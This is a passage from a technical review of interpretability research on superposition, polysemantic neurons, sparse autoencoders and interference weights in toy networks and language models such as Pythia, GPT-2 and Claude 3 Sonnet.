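The features in these experiments were independent of each other, but real features are not. For example, pictures with fur are more likely to contain ears. Elhage and colleagues imitated this by making some features always active together and others never active together.

The networks gave features that occur together perpendicular directions if there was room. In a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always appeared together, almost all the overlap was between features from different sets, even though the sets were unrelated. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions, which gives negative overlaps.

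When there was too little room to keep co-occurring features perpendicular, the networks placed them side by side. Three such pairs in two dimensions formed a hexagon if the features were very sparse. In a regular hexagon, each feature has an overlap of 0.5 with both of its neighbours, but the data link it only to its partner. The other neighbour belongs to a different pair. A researcher who measured only the overlap could not tell which neighbour was the partner.

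When the features were less sparse, the network merged each pair into a single direction that represented their sum. This direction did not distinguish the two features, so either one alone would partly activate the other.

Prieto and colleagues found helpful overlap in a network they trained to compress word lists. The word "Beatles" is too rare in their text to get much space of its own. When the input contained only that word, the network recovered almost none of it, but on real passages its output explained more than half of the variation in whether the word was present. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. The association between "Beatles" and these words reflects a real pattern in the data, as does the one between "December"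 and "Christmas".

Prieto and colleagues also trained small networks of different widths on 12 artificial features with circular correlations, like those between the months. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, so that related ones overlapped. Those with six to ten dimensions arranged them in opposite pairs, and at 12 dimensions each feature had its own. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 features fit into opposite pairs.

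A penalty on large weights has a similar effect to a narrow layer. If a network stores 10,000 words separately, each as a vector of length one, its squared weights add up to about 10,000. The total falls to about 800 if the network uses 800 shared directions that capture the main correlations between words.

The same network can contain both kinds of overlap. At a width of 800, a readout without a ReLU explained at least half of the variation in each of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear readout, which filtered out interference.

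In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call overlap between features structural if it reflects a real relationship, and incidental if the features share space only because they rarely occur together. Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. Features interfere with others in their own group but not with those in the other group.

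They propose finding such groups from the matrix WWᵀ, which does not depend on how the features are labeled. Each eigenspace is a set of directions that the matrix stretches by the same factor, and features interfere only if they share an eigenspace. For the original toy model, they prove that once the features use all the available capacity, each lies in a single eigenspace. Spurious associations could then arise only within a group. However, in the squaring network that Scherlis and colleagues studied, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group.

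The shape of a group does not show that its features are related. Elhage and colleagues found triangles and opposite pairs even among independent features. Conversely, Prieto and colleagues found meaningful shapes that crowding did not cause. A network that learned the relative positions of US cities stored each city's coordinates along two directions, so the cities formed a map even though no two were correlated in the data.

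### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

The original toy model shows that training can produce superposition, but it can't be used to study individual neurons because its middle layer has no ReLU to distinguish the neuron axes from other directions.

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss. When features were active on at least half of inputs, each neuron represented a single feature and the network dropped the rest. At activity rates between roughly 20% and 50%, three neurons each represented a single feature, while the other two shared three features. Below about 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic. Increasing sparsity was enough on its own to replace single-meaning neurons with polysemantic ones.

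Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that neurons can also become polysemantic by chance, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity. It differs from incidental overlap in Ivanov and colleagues' sense because the features don't need to share neurons.

One network resembles the original toy model but adds a penalty on the total size of the middle layer's activations. At the start of training, random weights connect every feature weakly to every neuron. The benefit of representing a feature makes each of that feature's weights grow in proportion to the weight's current size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount at each step. The largest weights therefore grow and the small ones disappear, until a single neuron represents the feature.

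In a layer of m neurons, any two features have a 1/m probability of having their largest starting weights on the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature creates a false signal for the other, and training drives the feature with the smaller weight off the neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the ReLU removes the false signal, so training doesn't separate the features. With n features, we expect about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

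For 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096, even though the wider layer has 16 neurons for every feature. Lecomte et al. trained networks across that range of widths, and the results matched the formula fairly well. The published version shows that noise in the neurons can produce the same effect as the penalty.

One weakness of the test is that each training input contained exactly one active feature. Two features that share a neuron with opposite signs cancel out when both are active, so training on inputs that contain both would penalise the sharing and might eliminate it. In real text, most pairs of unrelated concepts rarely occur together, so the penalty would be small but not zero.

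This result weakens two pieces of evidence for overlap from crowding. Chance sharing also differs between training runs, because it depends on the random starting weights, and it also becomes rarer as the layer gets wider. It can therefore be mistaken for crowding even when the layer has plenty of room. However, it should not cause priming in this network, because only sharing with opposite signs survives training, and that can hide a feature but not make an absent one appear.

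### What happens when a layer gets wider

If features interfere because they share neurons, spreading them over more neurons should improve a network's answers. But adding neurons also adds weights, which could help for other reasons. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) therefore increased the number of neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. They split each neuron into two or four, divided its inputs between the new neurons, and removed the smallest weights to offset the extra output connections.

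In their first example, Kong and colleagues trained a network to decide whether all four inputs were on in at least one of eight groups. Each group counts as one feature. With eight neurons, the network was right 78.7% of the time. They then split every neuron in two and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept each group's inputs together, but only to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

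Random splitting can help because two groups of four inputs interfere fully at a neuron only if all eight inputs reach it. According to Kong and colleagues' formula, doubling the number of neurons reduces the expected number of these collisions by a factor of about 128. In further tests, splitting helped most when the original network had few neurons relative to its number of features. Splitting also improved image classifiers, although a method that tried to keep related inputs together did no better there than random splitting.

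Kong and colleagues report that splitting neurons raised the features' capacity and made the neurons' weights less similar, and that accuracy rose with both changes. Part of this follows from the procedure, because new neurons that receive different inputs have perpendicular weights from the start, and more neurons allow a higher total capacity. The accuracy results are better evidence, especially because networks with the same numbers of neurons and weights generally did worse when their neurons shared inputs. But a gain in accuracy does not show which errors disappeared, and Kong and colleagues did not test whether one feature falsely activated another.

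Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how overlap changes with layer width, m, when the number of features stays fixed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. Their toy model is close to the original, but some features occur more often than others, as words do in language. When the network stored nearly all its features, the average squared overlap between the more strongly represented ones fell roughly in proportion to 1/m. The typical overlap therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes a layer about four times as wide. The loss also fell in proportion to 1/m, unless a few features were much more common than the rest.

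Common features had longer direction vectors and smaller overlaps than rare ones, a difference the average does not show. If overlap causes spurious associations in a network like this, they should mostly involve rare concepts.

Liu and colleagues also varied the penalty on large weights. A strong penalty made their networks drop features and so reduced superposition, whereas Prieto and colleagues found that a penalty brought related words closer together. The results probably differ because the two studies used different kinds of data. Features in Liu and colleagues' model are independent, so a network with small weights has to drop some of them, but correlated words can share directions.

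To compare the toy model with real systems, Liu and colleagues examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They looked at the output layer, which gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. Each token has its own direction in this layer, so the researchers could treat tokens as features and measure their overlaps. The average squared overlap again fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the models' prediction error that depends on size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91, close to the toy model's prediction.

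That agreement does not show that training arranged the tokens well, or that overlap causes the models' errors, because random directions follow the same 1/m pattern. Larger models also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement should come from processing in those layers. The number of tokens stays roughly fixed as a model family grows, but the number of features in its inner layers may not.

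Toy models show that features can overlap when they are sparse and space is limited, and that this overlap can cause false signals. How common those signals are in a large model depends on how many features it has, how often they are active and which ones occur together. Experimenters choose these properties in a toy model, but nobody has measured them for a whole language model. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks, and they suspect that the neat geometric shapes are at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

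## Observations of trained models

Researchers have to infer the features of a trained language model from its activations. They can choose a concept in advance and test whether they can detect it in the activations, or they can search the activations for recurring directions and then work out what each one means.

### Word vectors

Before transformers, many language systems represented each word by a word vector, a list of a few hundred numbers learned from the words that appear near it. An ambiguous word such as "tie" has only one vector, although it can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate meanings would have:

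tie ≈ α₁ × tie (clothing) + α₂ × tie (match) + α₃ × tie (fastening)

In their mathematical model of text, each weight is the fraction of the word's occurrences that have that meaning. To test this, they created ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words and replacing both words in each pair with one made-up word throughout Wikipedia. They then learned a vector for each made-up word while keeping the other words' vectors fixed. With ten pairs, the learned vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted ones. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, so 1 means the same direction.) The similarity was still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

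The learning method averages over all the contexts in which a word appears, so it would mix the meanings of "tie" however large the space was. If the vector for "tie" lies near both "trousers" and "goalless", clothing and football are linked because they share a word.

Word vectors seem to encode more meanings than they have dimensions. Arora and colleagues searched for a set of directions from which they could rebuild every word vector, using at most five directions per word. For vectors of 300 numbers, a set of about 2,000 directions worked best, so many must overlap. Most of the 2,000 lay near groups of related words, such as social media sites or parts of a cell. Searches from different random starting points found largely the same directions, which suggests that most reflect real structure in the vectors.

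The five directions for "tie" lay near words for clothing, sports seasons, match scores, electrical wiring and opera singers. Arora and colleagues say that the last one or two directions for a word are often mistakes, because their weights are too small to distinguish from noise. Even if all 2,000 directions searched were random, the closest one to any given vector would typically overlap with it by about 0.2. The link between "tie" and opera is therefore probably an error in the analysis, and there is no evidence that a system using the vector would confuse the two.

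### Probing for a chosen concept

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict whether the input has some property, such as being in French. If the probe also works on new text, the activations contain information about that property. Gurnee and colleagues limited their probes to a few neurons at a time to find out which neurons carry the information. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

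The three "social security" neurons described earlier came from a search for 21 such word pairs. The probes had to distinguish each pair from phrases that contained only one of its words, and many individual neurons did this almost perfectly. These neurons' other meanings showed up only on ordinary text. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of one neuron that responds to "prime factors" were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 examples would have taken the neuron for a detector of that fragment. Gurnee and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who called this kind of mistake an interpretability illusion.

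A probe may need several neurons to detect a feature even when the network does not use superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of the feature "is a living female soccer player", which a network could represent with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. A probe would need all three neurons to identify the feature, even though each neuron has only one meaning.

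Probing also revealed neurons that seem to have one meaning, mostly in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues set a neuron for French to zero, prediction error on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest, while error on other text hardly changed. They could not rule out that such a neuron also responds to something very rare.

Their main evidence for widespread superposition is indirect. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, a combination that toy models use to filter out interference. This fits the word-pair results, which also involved neurons from early layers. But one cannot tell from the weights alone how many features a layer stores.

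### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for directions without specifying any concepts in advance, whereas a probe can only find concepts that someone thought to test. They run the language model on a large amount of text, record one layer's activations at each token, and train the autoencoder to reconstruct those activations.

1. The encoder computes a strength for each entry in a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has dimensions. For activations x, the strength of entry i is fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ), where training sets the weights eᵢ and the bias bᵢ.
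2. The decoder gives each entry a direction dᵢ of length one and adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths. The reconstruction is x′ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where c is a fixed vector.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

|x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the entries, so most of them are zero on any one input. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers usually call the entries features, but they are only estimates of the features the language model uses, so they are called learned features below.

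The penalty makes these estimates slightly too low and reduces very weak activations to zero. If a single feature is active at strength a, the estimate f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2.

The penalty on total strength can also merge features. Suppose "French" and "law" have perpendicular directions and are both active at strength 1. Two separate entries have a total strength of 2, but one entry pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction at a strength of 1.41. If the two features often occur together in the text, the autoencoder may learn an entry for French law that reflects this pattern in the data, even if the language model stores no such feature.

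Barez and colleagues list other common failures, including entries that never activate, duplicate entries and single features that split into several. The learned features can also change with the autoencoder's random starting values. This makes it harder to test for overlap by comparing two language models, because a difference between their learned features may come from the autoencoders rather than the language models.

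### A language model with one layer

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) applied this method to a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries and studied one with 4,096 entries in detail.

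One learned feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share rises to 98% when the feature is strongly active and falls to 25% when it is barely active. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the feature's direction. Only one neuron had any Arabic script among its 20 strongest examples, and only in one of them, so someone studying the model one neuron at a time would have missed the feature.

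To compare learned features with neurons more generally, one of the researchers scored a random mix of both without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their strongest activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The median learned feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Any estimate of how many neurons have one meaning, including Cammarata's 70%, depends on which part of the activation range the examples come from.

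The dictionary left part of the model unexplained. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model lost 21% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. With the largest dictionary, the model lost 5.5%.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second language model from different random weights. It had a very similar Arabic feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. In both models, the feature strongly raised the logits of Arabic tokens. It also had small effects on the logits of thousands of other tokens, but these effects were largely unrelated between the two models, which is one sign that features overlap. The researchers suspect that the small effects are interference, which makes the models perform worse but is unavoidable because features share space. They did not test whether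 these effects change what either model writes.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Before settling on autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The researchers explain this using an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token.

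If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and assigns equal probability to the other three tokens when A is absent. Its average prediction error (log loss) is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

No readout can tell A from B, so this is not superposition, but it still causes a spurious association. When A is present, the model gives B's token a probability of one half, even though that token never follows A in the data. The shortage of neurons still causes the error, but here the model makes it on every input, not only when several features are active together. Prediction still improves overall, so further training would not remove the association unless the model had another neuron.

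### Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The study used activations from the middle of the model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. It produced three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. In the largest, about 12 million entries (35%) activated at least once in a test on 10 million tokens.

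Fewer than 300 learned features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The rest may contain features that the dictionaries missed. Anthropic did not publish the model's size, so outsiders cannot work out how crowded the layer is. By the earlier formula for random directions, 300 features active at strength 1 would cause typical interference of about 0.55 in a layer of 1,000 dimensions but only about 0.17 in one of 10,000.

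Few learned features corresponded to a single neuron. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the features they checked had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. In a random sample of 50 neurons, most fired in several unrelated contexts.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the description of each learned feature fitted about 1,000 pieces of text that activated it. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature was strongly active, the text was almost always about the bridge. When it was weakly active, the text was often about other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges.

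If overlap makes absent concepts look slightly present, the effect should appear in these weak activations. Templeton and colleagues list interference as a possible cause. They also suggest that the model may use weak activations to represent uncertainty or a related idea, that the autoencoder may have separated the features badly, or that a feature's description may be slightly wrong. A link from the Golden Gate Bridge to other landmarks could easily come from their related meanings. Weak activations on unrelated text would be better evidence for interference, but they could also be autoencoder errors.

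### Testing learned features by steering

One objection to all these results is that an autoencoder might only be finding patterns in the text. Activations depend on the input, so they would contain some of its patterns even if the language model had learned nothing. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the one-layer model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the resulting activations. It mostly found features for single words, and others they could not sensibly describe. Training had therefore added structure that the text alone does not explain.

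Steering tests a feature's description more directly. Researchers set the learned feature to a chosen strength, whatever the input, and observe how the model's output changes. They do not use this output to train the autoencoder, so an effect that matches the description is independent evidence that the description is right.

Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature is active on many kinds of programming errors. When they set it to three times its maximum, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they set it to a strongly negative value, the model ignored a real error and gave the output that the correct code would have produced. When they raised a feature for addition, the model treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as if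 it added them, and returned 3.

These experiments show that the learned directions affect the model in the expected way, so learned features are more than a summary of the text. The experiments are weaker evidence that the directions are exactly right. Suppose a learned direction overlaps with the model's real direction for the bridge by only 0.3. Setting the learned feature to ten times its maximum would still move the model's activations along the real direction by about three times that maximum, which might be enough to make the model talk about the bridge. Measuring interference requires the exact directions, because a small error in a direction can be larger than the overlap being measured.

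Steering at such high values also does not show what a feature does at its normal strength. Bricken and colleagues have better evidence of this for the one-layer model. When they removed the Arabic feature from text where it was naturally active, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script.

A further objection is that training may do little to improve an autoencoder's directions. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who restricted autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The shuffled-weights test does not rule out this objection, because it randomised the language model and trained the autoencoder normally. Steering may not rule it out either, since changing the output along a direction is a common way to evaluate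 an autoencoder. To show that training found better directions, researchers would have to run the same steering test on a restricted autoencoder and get clearly worse results.

If autoencoders can score well with nearly random directions, a good score does not show that the overlaps between learned features match the overlaps inside the model. This is a more serious problem for studying overlap than for detecting or changing a concept.

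### Words with two meanings

Some polysemantic neurons may be responding to a single word. For example, a neuron that fires for text about both lenders and riversides can seem to combine two unrelated concepts when it is responding to the word "bank" in both. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how common this is. Using text in which people had labelled the meaning of each word, they compared a model's activations for pairs of sentences that used either the same word with different meanings or different words with the same meaning.

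In all nine models tested, which had 110 million to 70 billion weights, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

In GPT-2, the gap between these two kinds of pair started at 74% of the full range between the most and least similar sentence pairs, and fell to 29% in later layers. For the vectors that represent words before any processing, the corresponding figure was 71% to 88%. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the effect is not merely inherited from the input. But GPT-2's figures start near the input's level and then fall below it, as we would expect if the input supplied word identity and later layers gradually replaced it with meaning. Either way, compression is not needed to explain this part of the sharing.

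Some features learned by autoencoders still mix meanings. Of the features that were active on ambiguous words (not of all learned features), 18% to 36%, depending on the model and layer, responded about equally to both meanings. A GPT-2 dictionary with four times as many entries gave almost the same result, so the mixing was not due to a small dictionary.

A feature that responds equally to two meanings of a word does not necessarily detect the word's spelling. One learned feature responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Those words are spelled differently, so something other than spelling must explain why the feature responds to all of them.

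Word identity also explains only part of the polysemanticity of neurons. When a neuron that a standard measure classed as polysemantic was active on two inputs, the inputs shared a word about 57% of the time, but Ait Hou and Hwa had chosen the text for its ambiguous words. When they corrected the measure for word identity, only 6.5% of these neurons in one GPT-2 layer, and 10.4% on average, no longer counted as polysemantic. They regard this as a low estimate, because the correction covered only the 50 clearest detectors for each word. A shared word also could not explain the neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text.

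Researchers tested what the neurons do by replacing their activations with average values. Disabling neurons that preferred one meaning of a word mainly hurt predictions in sentences with that meaning. Disabling the same number of neurons that responded to both meanings had little effect on predictions for either one. A neuron can therefore respond to two concepts without much affecting the model's predictions about them.

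Priming tests for interference should use concepts whose names have no words in common. If "bank" in a sentence about a river made a model more likely to mention money, the association would come from the shared word, and a wider layer might not remove it.

### How much polysemanticity comes from crowding

Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are common in trained models. Researchers found them in Pythia, Claude 3 Sonnet and the one-layer model. Even by Cammarata's estimate, about 30% of the neurons in his sample lack one main meaning. Researchers have not measured how many of these neurons are polysemantic because their layer encodes more concepts than it has neurons.

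To measure how crowded a layer is, researchers would first have to know how many features it stores, and that count depends on the dictionary they choose. In a one-layer model with a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues found that one of their larger dictionaries had more than a hundred entries that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts. Counting each entry as a separate feature makes the layer seem much more crowded than counting them all as variations of one feature.

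Researchers would also have to rule out the other causes for each neuron: a shared word, the chance sharing that Lecomte et al. found, and perpendicular directions that are not aligned with the neuron axes. Ruling out the last cause requires accurate feature directions, which current autoencoders may not provide.

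## Measuring connections that the data do not support

Researchers can also look for spurious associations in a model's weights. Activations depend on the text a researcher chooses to test, but the weights are the same for every input, so they can contain a link between two concepts that never appear together. Some of these links are also easier to interpret than learned features, because researchers already know what each input token and output logit stands for and do not need an autoencoder.

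### How overlap spreads to connections

When two layers store overlapping features, the connections between those features overlap too. Suppose an earlier layer stores "French" as (1, 0) and "law" as (0.6, 0.8), while a later layer stores "next word is *le*" as (1, 0) and "next word is *judge*" as (0.8, 0.6). The network needs only one connection, from "French" to "next word is *le*", with a strength of 1. A 2 × 2 weight matrix with 1 in the top left corner and 0 everywhere else can create this connection.

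French text then gives the later layer the activations (1, 0), which is the pattern for *le*. But English legal text gives it (0.6, 0), and the readout for *judge* returns 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.48. Researchers call this number the virtual weight from "law" to *judge*. If W is the weight matrix, uᵢ the direction of the earlier feature and vⱼ the readout direction of the later one, then

virtual weight from i to j = vⱼ · (Wuᵢ)

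| | To *le* | To *judge* |
|---|---|---|
| **From "French"** | 1 | 0.8 |
| **From "law"** | 0.6 | 0.48 |

*Virtual weights produced by a matrix that was meant to connect only "French" to* le*.*

The matrix produces four connections instead of one. French text now raises the English word *judge* by 0.8, a spurious association. The connection from "law" to *judge* is also a by-product, but a useful one. With only two features per layer, different readouts could remove the unwanted connections, but some usually remain when features outnumber dimensions.

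Chris Olah described this effect in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) and called it weight superposition. A connection of strength s from feature a to feature b adds

s × (overlap of a and c) × (overlap of b and d)

to the virtual weight from c to d. In wide layers, each of these contributions is tiny. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the product of two overlaps is about 0.001. But if the network packs a million connections of strength 1 between two such layers, the contributions add up like a random walk to a typical size of about 1. The unwanted virtual weights are then as large as the wanted ones.

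Olah noted that this kind of interference can help, as in the link from "law" to *judge*, whereas interference between features always seemed harmful. Prieto and colleagues later found that interference between features can also help when the features are correlated.

### Real weights and interference weights in a toy model

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) tested whether they could tell wanted connections from by-products. They started with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, using 20 dimensions and 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs. If we treat the input and the reconstruction as two layers, each feature should affect only itself, so 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights are needed and the other 9,900 should be zero. But they can't all be zero. If the network stores every feature at length one, the Welch bound implies that at least one pair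 must overlap by 0.2 or more.

The researchers removed each virtual weight in turn and measured how the loss changed. If the loss rose noticeably, they counted the weight as real. If it fell or barely changed, they counted it as an interference weight. They ran this test on an expanded version of the network, in which every virtual weight is a separate number. In the original network, a virtual weight is a product of other weights that also serve other connections, so they could not remove it on its own.

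Olah and colleagues also consider defining interference as the difference between an observed weight and the weight the network would have without compression. Under that definition, a single weight can be partly real and partly interference. Both definitions require too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model.

They then trained a second network from a different random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the sample of training data. They stopped training both networks early. The real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. When they trained the networks fully, the real weights agreed perfectly. The interference weights still did not agree, but they became more regular, as in the pentagon, where overlaps can take only two values.

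Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared the Arabic features of two language models. In the toy model, the researchers know which connections the task requires, so they can be sure that the differing weights are by-products. This makes interference a more plausible explanation for the pattern in the language models, but does not prove it. Olah and colleagues stopped training the toy model early because the result then looked more like the language models.

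Another experiment used 200 features, divided into two sets that never appeared together. Virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Negative weights between features that are never active together don't increase the training loss, because the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. Like the opposite pairs in earlier toy models, these weights make one feature suppress the other rather than prime it.

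Interference is hard to filter out because it doesn't only produce small weights. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) had real weights and apparent interference weights of similar size. To imitate this, Olah and colleagues trained a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions on a task in which features affect other features. Only about 200 of its 16,384 virtual weights should have been non-zero. The two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them, but the researchers could not find a version that still fully resembled the base64 case at the end of training.

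Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment in *Matryoshka attribution*. They reproduced its results consistently only when they kept the weights that compress the features fixed during training, which prevented the network from learning a better compression. They also object that removing one weight at a time misses the combined effects of several weights. Their method learns an order in which to remove weights, and removing the lowest-ranked ones brought the loss below that of the full network. Interference weights in this network therefore increased the loss when they acted together.

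A single weight can also serve two real connections. In an example from Olah and colleagues, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, and the network has to double each of them. One weight of 2 doubles both. If each connection added its own 2 to the weight, the total would be 4, which is too much. This is a problem for methods that try to divide a network's weights into a sum of separate mechanisms. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether those methods can separate real connections from interference in a network where the interference is known.

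### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same effect in a trained transformer. Their model has a residual stream of 256 dimensions, one attention layer (which brings in information from earlier tokens), one layer of 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. They left out normalisation, a step that rescales activations differently for each input, so they could calculate virtual weights exactly by multiplying matrices.

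Because the neurons were polysemantic, the researchers replaced them with 4,096 features learned by a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. They then computed all the virtual weights between tokens, positions in the text, learned features and logits. This turned the model's 2.9 million weights into about 331 million virtual ones.

There are 16.8 million direct connections from each token to each possible next token, but the model has to produce them from two tables with a total of 2.1 million numbers. It therefore cannot set each connection independently.

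One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, which appears in capitals in some academic paper titles. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of the three paths to the logits ranks "E" first. The attention path ranks "ely" first, the path through the neurons ranks "ATION" first, and the direct path, which combines the current token with its position, ranks "Mrs" first. The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that scores fairly well on all three paths.

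The token "IN" by itself has its largest virtual weight to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the model's training set, so this connection makes the prediction worse whenever it changes the output. Turner and colleagues argue that nothing in training would have favored a large weight here if each virtual weight could have been set separately. They believe this is the first interference weight identified in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

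The example does not depend on the transcoder, because both ends of the connection are tokens. However, the overlap may not be arbitrary. "IN" often begins a word and "utions" ends many words, so the model may have learned a general link between word beginnings and endings that happens to be wrong for this pair. Training several copies of the model from different random weights would help separate these explanations, because a weight that comes from an arbitrary overlap should change between copies, while a learned link between types of token is more likely to reappear.

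### Why a large weight can have little effect

Turner and colleagues use two measures to judge a virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much removing the weight changes the model's output probabilities, averaged over a large amount of text. Helpfulness is the average change in loss, so a weight is helpful if removing it raises the loss and harmful if removing it lowers the loss. Effectiveness has no sign, so a highly effective weight can be helpful or harmful.

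For a weight w that leads directly to a logit, they estimate

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

Here s is the strength of the source, which is 1 when the token is present and 0 when it is not, and p is the probability the model assigns to the target token. If the target is very unlikely, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so even a large weight has almost no effect.

The loss is measured in nats, and an increase of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability. Suppose a virtual weight adds 2 to the logit of a token that never comes next. If the other paths keep that token's probability at 0.0001, removing the weight lowers the loss by only about 0.00009 nats. If the token's probability were 0.2, removing the same weight would lower the loss by 0.19 nats, about 2,200 times as much.

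This also explains why training leaves such weights in place. Training corrects a wrong token's logit in proportion to the token's probability. Once other paths have made "utions" very unlikely after "IN", training does little to change the connection.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Of those, the weight to "T" ranked first and the weight to "E" second, and the other leading tokens were also plausible endings in capitals. The spurious connection exists in the model, but on ordinary text the other paths usually outweigh it.

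However, that depends on the context. According to the formula for effectiveness, an interference weight has its largest effect when the model already assigns the target token a fairly high probability. A priming test is therefore more likely to detect a false association when the model is already close to predicting the unrelated word.

Other parts of the model show that neither size nor effectiveness completely separates real weights from interference. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text led to Chinese characters and punctuation and were helpful. A feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to Arabic script, which were ineffective or harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list but left some harmful weights near the top.

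Large weights can also cancel out. A feature that is active on new lines in computer code received large inputs from the token's position through two paths, but their effects were almost exactly opposite. Their sum was roughly constant and never exceeded about 30% of what the feature needed to become active. Someone who looked only at the largest weights would have concluded that the feature detects positions in the text.

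### How much interference affects the whole model

To see how much the model relies on its virtual weights, Turner and colleagues removed them in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them (about 232 million) raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the model's loss on new text was 3.38 nats, and random guessing would give 8.32. Because this test removes millions of weights together, it partly addresses the objection that removing them one at a time misses their joint effects.

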